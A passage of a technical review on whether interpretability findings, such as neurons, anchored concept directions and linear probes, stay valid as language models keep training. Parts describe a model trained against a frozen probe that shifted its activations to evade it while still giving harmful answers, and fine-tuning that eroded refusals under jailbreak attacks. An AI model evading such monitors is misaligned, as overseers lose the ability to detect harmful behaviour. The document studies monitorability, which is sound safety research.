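In the string circuit, the neuron that records the type of quotation mark is number 460 in its layer. The training method doesn't favor that position, so a new training run could put the same signal elsewhere. Developers who find the neuron can monitor the signal there only as long as the neuron keeps its role.

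The connections can change during sparse training. A weight that the code has set to zero still gets an update at the next step, and it returns if that update makes it larger than the smallest weight the code keeps. If that smallest weight is 0.02, a zero weight has to pass 0.02 in one step, or the code sets it to zero again. Such swaps probably become rare toward the end of training, when the steps are small, but they could start again if developers fine-tune the model with larger steps. If developers fine-tune without the limit on nonzero weights, all the missing connections can return.

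They could instead freeze the pattern of zeros. Yan and colleagues did this after replacing all the attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small with sparse ones. They trained only the nonzero values, which kept every unit connected to the same channels. This prevents new connections, but a unit's role can still change. For example, if the sign of one incoming weight flips, the quotation-mark neuron could respond the same way to both kinds of mark.

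No published study seems to have followed a circuit in a sparse model through further training. The closest evidence is from Gao and colleagues, who found that training on more tokens improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. They compared different training runs, so it is unclear whether existing circuits grew or longer training led to different ones.

There is more evidence for ordinary models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) cites earlier work which found that circuits for tracking objects in a text persisted through fine-tuning. Other work found that a model can keep the same algorithm during training while different attention heads take over parts of it. A stable algorithm would be enough for someone who wants to understand the model, but a monitor attached to the original heads would stop working.

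Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning in models with hidden behaviors. The comparison helped an auditor find those behaviors. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during pretraining, which suggests that many neurons keep their meaning. But a neuron can also become part of a new behavior, so its activity may no longer indicate the same thing as before.

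Sheng and Fu's own experiments show how easily a comparison between circuits can mislead. They trained transformers to choose the next step of short logical proofs, then compared the circuits of a dense model and a separately trained model with 75% of its weights set to zero. The connections in the circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than random selections would. The ten most important attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule had broken the ties in the same way for both models. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. Using the same fixed rule to compare checkpoints of a single model could make a circuit look more stable than it is.

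## Tying a concept to a direction chosen in advance

Unlike sparse training, a direction anchor lets developers choose where a network stores a concept. It is a training penalty that pulls the concept toward a direction chosen in advance. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) introduced a method of this kind that needs labels for fewer than 0.1% of training examples. So far, the method has been used only for color concepts.

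Fraser gives the main reason for the method in *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, a Manifund funding page that describes the project and its results. A search after training may miss some of the directions that carry a concept, much as the search of the maze-solving network missed parts that steered it toward the cheese.

### The penalties

The method first scales every activation vector $z$ to length 1, giving $\hat z = z / \lVert z \rVert$. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. Training then adds as many as three kinds of penalty to the ordinary loss, each with its own weight. Here $v$ is the chosen direction, and $\hat z_1$ is the coordinate reserved for the concept.

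| Penalty | Formula | Examples it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | average of $(\hat z_i \cdot \hat z_j)^{100}$ over pairs in a batch | All |
| Anchor | $1 - \hat z \cdot v$ | Those with a label for the concept |
| Repulsion | $\hat z_1^{\,2}$ | All |

Separation keeps the activations from bunching together. It raises the cosine between two activations to a high power, so it affects only close neighbors. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair at 0.9 contributes 0.00003. The anchor pulls labeled examples toward $v$, and repulsion keeps everything else out of the reserved coordinate.

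Repulsion also acts on the concept itself, so it works against the anchor. Suppose pure red gets a label 8% of the time, as in the color experiments, and let $c$ be its cosine with the anchor. With weights $\lambda_a$ for the anchor and $\lambda_r$ for repulsion, the two penalties on red average

$$0.08\,\lambda_a (1 - c) + \lambda_r c^2$$

which is smallest at $c = 0.04\,\lambda_a/\lambda_r$. If repulsion has a tenth of the anchor's weight, red settles at a cosine of 0.4, leaving the other loss terms aside. It can reach the anchor only if repulsion has at most 4% of the anchor's weight. This may be one reason why Fraser and Wielopolski had to change the weights during training. In the models with repulsion, they made it strong at first to clear the coordinate, then weakened it and let the anchor take over. They found no fixed weights that worked well in any of their experiments.

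### Suppressing red

Fraser and Wielopolski tested the method on small autoencoders that receive a color's red, green and blue values and encode them as four or five numbers. They anchored red to the first coordinate and trained 60 models per experiment from different random starting points. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training samples had a label for red. The training samples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of 512 colors, so pure red appeared about 190 times. It was labeled about 15 of those times, and the other labels went to similar shades.

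To suppress red in a trained model, they subtracted the part of each activation that points along the anchor:

$$\hat z' = \hat z - (\hat z \cdot v)\,v$$

If $v = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and a reddish color is at $\hat z = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)$, their dot product is 0.8, so suppression leaves $(0, 0.6, 0, 0)$. Pure red at $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ becomes all zeros, and a color at $(0, 0.6, 0.8, 0)$ doesn't change. If the decoder is roughly linear, the squared error grows with the square of what suppression removes, so the reddish color should have about 64% of the squared error of pure red.

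The results closely matched the prediction. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity as $R^2$, the share of the variation in error across colors explained by squared similarity to red. It averaged 0.95 over the 60 models and ranged from 0.88 to 0.99. The first column of numbers in the table below shows the increase in error for the most selective model, from the project's notebook *Experiment 2.4.1*. The other columns show the results of deleting the coordinate, and the last one comes from *Experiment 2.9.1*.

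| Color | Suppression, anchor only | Deletion, anchor only | Deletion, anchor and repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| Orange | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.143 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Lime | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Teal | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 |
| Cyan | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.000 |
| Purple | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Pink | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.124 |

On Manifund, Fraser argues that this is the only localization method whose side effects developers can bound from the geometry before they intervene. The experiments support a weaker claim, that the geometry gives a good and useful forecast of which colors an intervention will damage, without guaranteeing anything about a new model. Fraser and Wielopolski's theoretical errors for red, 0.25 for suppression and 0.333 for deletion, assume that the model produces middle gray or a random color. The measured errors are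 slightly above both. The prediction for other colors also assumes that similar colors end up at small angles to each other, which Fraser and Wielopolski had to check after training.

### Why deleting red also deleted cyan

Suppression is reversible, so it offers little protection once developers publish a model's weights. To remove red permanently, Fraser and Wielopolski zeroed all the weights that write to the first coordinate or read from it. With only the anchor in place, this damaged cyan as badly as red.

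Cyan is the opposite of red, and the autoencoder had placed it at the opposite end of the same coordinate. Subtracting the first coordinate from $(-1, 0, 0, 0)$ leaves zeros, so suppression would have erased cyan too if the researchers hadn't limited it to activations within 90 degrees of the anchor. Deleting weights, however, removes both ends of the coordinate.

Repulsion solved this after more than one attempt. The notebook *Experiment 2.9* describes a model trained with a penalty that only kept colors away from the end opposite red. Deleting red's coordinate from that model removed far more than red. The model had four coordinates, which was probably too few. Colors vary in three ways, and so do the points on a sphere in four dimensions. Deleting one coordinate leaves a sphere whose points vary in only two ways, so some colors have to merge. The final version had a fifth coordinate, an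 extra hidden layer in both the encoder and the decoder, and repulsion from both the whole of red's coordinate and the end opposite red. Deleting red's coordinate from this version left cyan completely intact.

It was also much less reliable. Selectivity averaged 0.86 but ranged from 0.06 to 0.98 across the 60 models, and the table shows the best one. After deletion, the model scales whatever remains of the activation back up to length 1, so red can end up almost anywhere. Fraser later found that the variation between runs disappears if developers choose where the deleted concept should go.

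### Anchoring red in a small transformer

In September 2026, Fraser reported the first results in a transformer. The model completes equations such as "red + blue = purple", with a vocabulary of 216 colors. Each position has a hidden state of 64 numbers, which the model scales to length 1. Without an anchor, every color was nearly perpendicular to every coordinate, which is normal in 64 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.125. This left room to assign one coordinate to red.

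Fraser labeled whole equations instead of single tokens, because a label for ordinary text would probably also cover a whole passage. About 0.12% of the training lines had a label. Pure red accounted for 31% of the labeled lines and the ten reddest colors for 85%. Red moved to the chosen coordinate, and the accuracy of every anchored version stayed within 0.02 of the ordinary model's.

The first version pulled too much along with it, in two ways.

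Other colors moved toward the anchor along with red. Fraser corrected this by adding the repulsion penalty and keeping it strong for longer. Colors unlike red then became nearly perpendicular to the anchor again, while reddish ones stayed partly aligned.

Other positions in the equation moved as well. The label doesn't show which token is red, so the anchor initially pulled equally on all of them, including the plus sign and the equals sign. Fraser replaced the plain average over positions with mellowmax, which acts here as a soft minimum. If $d_t$ is the anchor penalty at position $t$ and $n$ is the number of positions, the penalty for the line is

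$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e^{-\beta d_t}\right)$$

Each position's share of the pull is proportional to $e^{-\beta d_t}$, so most of the pull goes to positions already close to the anchor. Suppose the red token has a penalty of 0.3 and the other four positions have a penalty of 1. With $\beta = 5$, the red token gets 89% of the pull, compared with 20% under a plain average.

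The pull settled on the red token without help, although it could have reinforced the wrong position. This is probably because the plus sign occurs in every equation, so repulsion pushes it away from the anchor far more often than a label pulls it closer. When either color in the sum could be red, the pull settled on the correct one in each line. It worked as well as a version in which Fraser specified the position. The soft minimum has to be gentle, because only the gentlest setting kept reddish colors partly aligned in every run.

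As of the latest update on Manifund, also from September, Fraser had not yet tried to suppress or delete red in the transformer. *SCA2*, the project's code page, lists such tests as the next step, along with anchoring an operation such as addition.

### Does red stay once the penalties stop?

The training schedules give slight evidence that red stays near its anchor after the penalties end. Both autoencoder notebooks reduce all the penalties to zero by step 1,425 of 1,500, so the last 75 steps trained only on reconstruction, with the learning rate still at least half its maximum. At the end of training, red was on average about 4 degrees from the anchor in the models without repulsion and about 3 degrees in those with it. In the worst model, it was about 14 degrees away.

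Red therefore didn't drift far in 75 steps. This was an easy test, because the data stayed the same and didn't push red away. But nothing held red in place, since rotating all the activations and adjusting the neighboring weights to match leaves the reconstruction loss unchanged. Even a weak push from new data could therefore move red.

Earlier experiments in the same project suggest that new data can do this. *Side quests in curriculum learning and regularization* describes autoencoders trained first on six colors, then on all hues, and finally on darker and paler colors. Although a penalty held the key colors in place after the first phase, about a quarter of the runs ended with colors out of order. That problem began in the first phase, when the model had seen too few colors to form a suitable structure. But new colors also deformed the arrangement badly unless the researchers introduced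 them with a low weight or learning rate. Training on all colors from the start worked much better.

Fine-tuning usually goes the other way, from broad to narrow data, and the post suggests that this may be easier. No one has published a test in which an anchored model trains further on new data without the penalties, so it is unknown whether the concept would stay in place.

Developers could also keep the anchor on at the same weight during fine-tuning if they had labels for the new data, since a constant anchor weight worked as well as a changing one in the transformer. They could also penalize moving away from the anchored checkpoint. Repulsion is harder to maintain. With a constant repulsion weight of the same total strength, similar colors lost their partial alignment with red.

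### From red to deception

*Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, the project's first report on anchoring, acknowledges that color is an unusually easy case. A formula gives the exact redness of every color, whereas people disagree about what counts as deception.

Fraser and Wielopolski's method worked well with deliberately noisy labels, but the noise was random, as in the test of GRAM with missing labels. Labels for deception would probably have systematic gaps, such as misleading answers in which every sentence is true. For unlabeled examples, the anchor term in the earlier formula disappears and only repulsion remains, so the best cosine is 0. The penalty therefore pushes these examples off the coordinate that developers monitor, unless they resemble the labeled ones closely enough to move with them. That coordinate might then represent obvious lies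 but not subtle ones.

The labels also determine whether the coordinate is related to the model's goals. A label such as "this passage contains a lie" would anchor deception as a subject, which a model needs to understand to summarize a crime novel or detect fraud. Deleting that coordinate could make the model worse at recognizing lies without making it less likely to lie. Fraser plans to test this distinction in the color model by checking whether suppression can stop the model from completing "red + blue =" while leaving it able to judge whether a completed equation is true.

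A single direction may not be enough either. According to *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, refusal and harmful compliance appear to depend on structure distributed across a model's activations. For such cases, one version of Sparse Concept Anchoring penalizes labeled examples for using coordinates outside a chosen group. Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colors to two coordinates, where the hues can form a wheel. Deleting both coordinates raised the error by 0.33 for red, 0.31 for cyan and 0.16 for lime, and left black, gray and white intact. For deception, nobody knows how many coordinates to reserve. Reserving too many would waste capacity, and too few would leave part of the concept outside the group.

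Jesse Hoogland, who heads the research group Timaeus and recommended the project for funding, supports this kind of training-time work but is wary of starting with a concept as abstract as deception. Fraser agrees and plans to begin with sentiment, formality and refusal in a small language model. The main candidate for a later safety test is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

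### A second copy elsewhere

The most serious objection is that a network can put a concept where developers want it and also keep it somewhere else. The anchor penalty reaches zero once labeled examples point in the chosen direction, even if the network has another way to tell that they are red. Unlike gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues used to confine "California" to one dimension in the masked layers, anchoring doesn't block labeled examples from updating other parts of the network.

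The autoencoder leaves little room for a second copy, because the decoder receives only a vector of four or five numbers, with length 1. If red has a cosine of $c$ with the anchor, the other coordinates have a length of $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, which is about 0.08 at the average cosine of 0.997. This remainder could still distinguish red from other colors, and deletion rescales it to length 1. The decoder produced the wrong color for red after deletion, so it had not learned to use the remainder, but a newly trained decoder might. Fraser and Wielopolski also note that deleted colors may have unusually small activations before the rescaling, and an attacker could use this to work out what is missing.

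A transformer has much more room to represent red outside the chosen direction. Even at a cosine of 0.95, the other 63 coordinates have a combined length of 0.31, and later layers can amplify a weak signal. Layers can also use attention to retrieve information about red from other positions.

The color model almost certainly keeps some information about red outside the anchored coordinate. Violet contains some red, which the model must account for when it mixes violet with another color. Yet its representation of violet is nearly perpendicular to the anchor, as are those of other colors that aren't reddish. Linear probes could also recover the red, green and blue components of every color about as well as in ordinary models, although this comparison was noisy. The anchored coordinate therefore seems to mark colors close to pure red, while other coordinates record how much red a color contains.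 If they do this for pure red too, the model may still mix it correctly after developers delete the anchored coordinate.

Larger models have shown this kind of redundancy. When Sen Sharma and colleagues cut off the attention heads they had identified for a sub-goal, other heads took over. In experiments where researchers restrained selected features during fine-tuning, misaligned behavior came back after long training, apparently through other features or layers.

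Fraser could check whether the existing color transformer holds a second copy of red. After setting the anchored coordinate to zero in every layer, Fraser would fit a new probe for red to the other 63 coordinates and test whether the model still completes equations that contain red. If the probe succeeds but the model fails, the other coordinates still contain information about red that the model doesn't use, and a short relearning test would show how easily it could learn to use it. If both succeed, developers can use the anchor to find red but not to control it.

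## Penalties that hold a network near an earlier checkpoint

Developers often have a finished model and a probe that works on it. If they want to keep training the model, they can add a penalty for moving away from the saved checkpoint. The penalty is meant to keep a concept where the checkpoint stores it, so that the old probe still works. This differs from the direction anchors in the color experiments, which assign a concept to a chosen place.

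The approach comes from continual learning, which studies how a network can learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. The classic penalties, most of them from 2016 to 2018, were designed to preserve performance on old tasks. But a network can keep its performance while changing where it stores its concepts, so whether a penalty keeps concepts in place depends on what it constrains.

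### Weights, outputs or activations

The simplest penalty holds the weights. If $\theta^*$ stands for the checkpoint's weights and $\theta$ for the current ones, training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new data and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This L2 penalty treats all weights alike. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from 2017, multiplies each term by the weight's importance for the old task:

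$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The importance $F_i$ is high if a small change in the weight would strongly affect the probabilities the model gives to outputs $y$ on old inputs $x$. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar methods. Synaptic intelligence measures how much each weight helped reduce the loss during training, and memory aware synapses measures how sensitive the output is to each weight.

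Another kind of penalty holds the outputs. Learning without Forgetting, from 2016, trains the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs, which is a form of distillation. Language-model developers usually penalize the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta}(y \mid x)}$$

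In this form, the penalty is largest where the new model assigns almost no probability to a token that the old model rated likely. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reverses the order of the two models, which mainly penalizes the new model for assigning probability to tokens that the old model rated very unlikely. The researchers were teaching language models a made-up word, "blorked". At each weight update, they computed the penalty on 100 ordinary sentences from a pool of 10,000 taken from Wikipedia and books.

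A third kind holds the activations, either completely or only along a chosen direction $r$:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert h_{\theta}(x) - h_{\theta^*}(x) \rVert^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(\left(h_{\theta}(x) - h_{\theta^*}(x)\right)\cdot r\right)^2\right]$$

RMU, which Jin and colleagues use for the cleanup in REX, includes the complete version for retain data.

### A rotation that no output reveals

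A small network with one input, $x = 1$, and two hidden units shows how much the choice matters. The first layer's weights are $u = (1, 0)$, so the hidden state is $h = (1, 0)$. The output weights are $v = (4, 0)$, so the score for refusing a request is $v \cdot h = 4$, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 98%. A probe that reads the first hidden unit returns 1.

Suppose further training rotates the hidden state by 60 degrees, to $(0.5, 0.87)$, and changes the output layer's weights to $(2, 3.46)$, which undoes the rotation. The two hidden numbers now contribute 1 and 3 to the score, so it is still 4. The outputs are identical, so the KL penalty is zero, but the old probe returns only 0.5, half the original signal. The squared distance between the old and new hidden states is $2 - 2\cos 60° = 1$, so the activation penalty is 1.

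In the converse case, the hidden state stays at $(1, 0)$ and the output weights change to $(-4, 0)$. The probe still returns 1 and the activation penalty is zero, but the refusal probability falls to 2%. The table gives each penalty at a strength of 1.

| Penalty | Rotation that the output layer undoes | Output layer reverses its use of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| L2 on weights | 17 | 64 |
| EWC | 0.14 | 1.13 |
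| KL on outputs | 0 | 3.86 |
| Activations | 1 | 0 |

Both weight penalties are positive in both cases, but they are also positive for changes that developers want, since a network can't learn without changing its weights. EWC's penalty for the rotation is relatively small because EWC is derived from the output penalty. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately a sum of squared weight changes and products of pairs of them, and EWC keeps only the squares. EWC therefore preserves the model's outputs more directly than the location where the model stores a concept.

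Penalizing outputs and activations together covers both cases, at least on the inputs for which developers compute the penalties.

Something like the rotation happens in real models when training rewards moving a concept. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained to lower the score of a probe for harmful or dishonest answers, with a KL penalty that held their outputs on harmless instructions near the original model's. When the researchers kept the probe for harmful answers frozen, the model moved its activations to the harmless side of the probe's boundary and kept giving harmful answers. When they updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer, and a new probe trained afterward could detect the concept about as well as a probe on the original model could. This is a harsher test than ordinary fine-tuning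 because the loss directly rewarded evading the probe, but it shows that a KL penalty on outputs does not keep an old probe valid.

### When the concept stays but the behavior changes

Experiments have also found the converse case. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the larger one. After fine-tuning, a newly trained probe for whether a request is harmful was still about 98% accurate, but a probe for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

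Zhu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests but no longer act on that recognition. This conclusion is too strong, because the models still failed to fulfill about 75 to 80% of these requests. But a monitor based on the first probe would have shown almost no change while the rate of harmful answers doubled.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a similar result for edited weights. The researchers wrote a steering direction into a model's weights, then fine-tuned the model. The model sometimes largely returned to its old behavior, even though the edit remained. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random ones, but these changes were nearly perpendicular to the ones that would have reversed the edit. So the old behavior must have come back through other parts of the model.

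### How far concepts move without a penalty

Whether a penalty is worth using depends on how much a concept would move without it. Duan's frozen probes lost substantial accuracy in about half of the fine-tuning cases. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports much smaller losses. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was trained on 800,000 examples produced with a stronger reasoning model.

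The direction from harmless to harmful requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test and −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts.

Geometry explains part of this. If the activations for harmless and harmful requests form two round clouds of equal size, a probe whose direction is off by an angle $\theta$ keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation. For a probe whose AUC would be 0.95 after refitting, a rotation of 30 degrees lowers the AUC only to about 0.92, while one of 60 degrees lowers it to about 0.79. In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than the 82 to 86% that the angles predict, probably because some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' output.

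There was some loss despite the unchanged AUC. Harmful requests were easier to detect in the successors, and a refitted probe beat the old one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. The old alarm threshold also became less suitable. The probes gave false alarms on 29 to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in the base models, and on 38 to 68% in the distilled ones. This fits Shire and Kim's finding that a frozen probe can still rank prompts well when its threshold fails.

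Tsatsos also measured 38 directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most of them rotated by similar amounts during distillation, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety. Reinforcement learning changed the activations far less, and in the available checkpoints their cosine similarity to the base model's activations was at least 0.9998.

Sparse autoencoders usually transfer well too, with exceptions. According to studies that Tsatsos summarizes, an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. But the base autoencoder for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Another study, covering several model families, found that reconstruction was 7 to 8% worse and that the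 features activated in different patterns. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics changed mainly a small subset of the features.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks such changes by encoding every checkpoint with the same autoencoder. It defines a feature's drift as its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start. Like a frozen probe, this measure can mislead if a concept rotates away from its feature, because the drift is then negative even though the concept may be as strong as before.

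Steering vectors seem to transfer less completely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve a model's mathematical performance when added to its activations. Vectors moved from a fine-tuned model to its base model gave 28 to 74% of the improvement that the base model's own vectors gave.

### A pull toward the starting weights

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how long a concept lasts after a model stops expressing it. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, much like synonyms. In the main experiment, each symbol had six expansions, and they then fine-tuned the model on text that used only three of them.

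The model soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. But when they occurred in its input, it still treated them as equivalent to the others and used them to predict what came next. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to different causes. The new data pushes consistently against producing the deleted expansions, so the weights move a distance proportional to $\eta t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the number of steps. The data doesn't push for or against the old representation, which erodes through random variation between batches. This variation moves the weights a distance proportional to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. A behavior therefore takes time proportional to $1/\eta$ to change, while a representation takes time proportional to $1/\eta^2$ to erode. Experiments with three learning rates confirmed both predictions.

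This suggests a way to hold a network loosely near an earlier checkpoint without a penalty. If developers divide the learning rate by three and train for three times as many steps, the behavior changes as much as before, but the random drift is about 58% as large.

Luo and colleagues also tested an explicit pull. At every step, they moved each weight a small fraction of the way back toward its starting value:

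$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda\,(\theta^* - \theta)$$

A strong enough pull toward the earlier checkpoint stopped the weights from moving away, and the old representation lasted throughout the experiment, up to 10 million steps. The model still stopped producing the deleted expansions just as quickly, because this required only a small change in the weights. Weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, sped up the loss of the representation.

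Luo and colleagues fitted new probes at every checkpoint, using text with the retained expansions, and tested them on the deleted ones. The results show that the model still grouped the synonyms together, but not whether the group stayed in the same direction, so they don't establish that an old probe would still work. Keeping the weights close to the checkpoint probably also limits how far the direction rotates, but they didn't measure this.

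They found the same two speeds in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representation of French deteriorated only after that.

### Anchoring refusal during fine-tuning

The experiments closest to goals hold activations along a direction associated with refusing harmful requests. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, computed this direction $r$ in each layer as the average activation on malicious instructions minus the average on harmless ones. When they recomputed it during fine-tuning, they found that it drifted in all three models they studied, and fastest early in training. Their method, ProCon, penalizes changes in how far each activation extends along the original direction:

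$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\text{layers, tokens}} \left| r \cdot h_{\theta} - r \cdot h_{\theta^*} \right|\right]$$

They fine-tuned the models on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue, then attacked them with malicious instructions, many of which used tricks to prevent a refusal. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The table gives the average success rates.

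| Training | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty early, then none | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong early penalty and 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

In every version in the table, accuracy on reasoning problems stayed within 1 point of ordinary fine-tuning. The safety examples account for only part of the result in the last row. On Llama 2, adding them without any penalty gave a success rate of 35.3%.

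Du and colleagues applied the penalty early in training, for about 4 passes through the data on the Llama models and 16 on Qwen2, then switched to ordinary fine-tuning. The refusal direction still ended closer to its original position than without the penalty. Keeping a very light penalty on afterwards gave no reliable benefit. An early penalty can therefore have an effect that lasts after it is removed, at least while the training data stays the same. Training takes longer, however, because the models gained little reasoning ability during the early phase.

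Zhu and colleagues used a similar penalty to restore safety in their two Qwen2.5 models. The penalty is the squared movement along a direction, averaged over selected layers. They defined the direction by comparing refusals with compliant answers to the same harmful requests, so it should reflect the decision to refuse rather than the recognition of harm.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, penalizing five layers was enough to cut the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 25.3% to 11.3%. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers first penalized seven layers. Movement in those layers fell almost to zero, but it continued in later layers and safety didn't recover. After they extended the penalty to 14 layers, the share fell from 20.3% to 10.0%, the same as before fine-tuning. Du and colleagues also found that penalizing only the last layer worked much less well than penalizing all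 layers. Holding a concept still in some layers evidently doesn't stop the rest of the network from changing how it handles the same inputs.

Part of the recovery came from losing some of the new skill. The 7-billion-parameter model became safer because it used extended reasoning less often, although the fine-tuning examples demonstrated it. On graduate-level science questions, the penalized models scored 2.7 and 4.4 points below the ones fine-tuned without a penalty. The evidence is also narrow, because the same data didn't produce the pattern of lost safety and preserved reasoning in models from two other families or in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Those models therefore had no comparable loss for the penalty to repair.

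### Fixed places for image classes

Image search services have a similar problem with a more direct solution. They store a feature vector for every picture in their collection, and normally have to recompute all the vectors when they switch to a new model. In 2020, Shen and colleagues proposed training new models to be backward compatible, so that a new vector for one picture can be compared with an old vector for another. Pictures of the same thing should be at least as close as they were under the old model, and pictures of different things at least as far apart.

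One way to do this is to fix the last layer before training. A classifier compares an image's features with one vector per class, and *CoReS* (2021) sets these vectors to the corners of a regular geometric shape and never trains them. The rest of the network has to learn features that point toward the right corner. If the shape is a simplex, the cosine between the vectors to any two of its $K$ corners is $-1/(K-1)$, so the vectors are 120 degrees apart for three classes and almost perpendicular for 100. Developers can also reserve corners for classes that don't exist yet, so that a new class doesn't push the old ones out of place.

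Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2024) proved in *Stationary Representations* that features learned this way optimally approximate the formal definition of compatibility. However, the ordinary loss aligns only each class's average position. *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need* (2026) adds a contrastive loss, which compares examples with one another, to preserve finer structure between updates.

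Doing the same for the concepts in a language model would be hard. Each training image belongs to exactly one class, but a passage can be about biology and also contain a lie, and nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model will need. Equal spacing also discards information about which concepts resemble each other. Still, the reserved corners are useful because they leave room for new concepts without moving the old ones.

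### Keeping the old and learning the new

A penalty strong enough to prevent all change would also prevent learning. Ning and colleagues measured this trade-off by training Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, on eight tasks in a row, including summarizing meetings, completing code and answering science questions. The table shows the average score on each task right after the model learned it, and the average share of that score it kept at the end.

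| Method | Score right after learning | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.564 | 69% |
| EWC, moderate ($\lambda = 100$) | 0.584 | 90% |
| EWC, strong ($\lambda = 10{,}000$) | 0.412 | 99% |
| Penalty on features, no stored data | 0.580 | 93% |
| Penalty on features, stored data | 0.570 | 97% |

Ning and colleagues ran the strong version of EWC only once. It prevented nearly all forgetting, but the network learned far less, which they attribute partly to weights that serve many purposes. By their measure, protecting the neurons important for one task constrained another task's features 91 to 96% as strongly as the protected task's own features. This is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, though a neuron with one main job can still be useful for several tasks.

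Their own method penalizes changes in the features of a sparse autoencoder that stays frozen during training. If $d_i$ is the average change in feature $i$, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i p_i\,\max(0,\ d_i - \varepsilon)^2$$

where $p_i$ is how strongly the feature needs protection and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of change allowed without penalty. One version stores no old data and protects the features that the current task doesn't use. The other stores activations for 200 text sequences from each earlier task and protects all features on those sequences. With feature penalties, protecting one task constrained the other task's features only 43 to 61% as strongly as its own.

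Both versions also require a minimum change in the features that the new task uses. In a single run without stored data, the average final score fell from 0.538 to 0.480 when the researchers removed this requirement. When they lowered $\varepsilon$ too far, training became unstable and the score fell to 0.420, so some slack seems necessary.

When neither method stored old data, the feature penalty's average final score was slightly higher than EWC's (0.539 versus 0.524), but the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. The feature penalty needs 197 kilobytes of storage per task, compared with 6.5 gigabytes for EWC.

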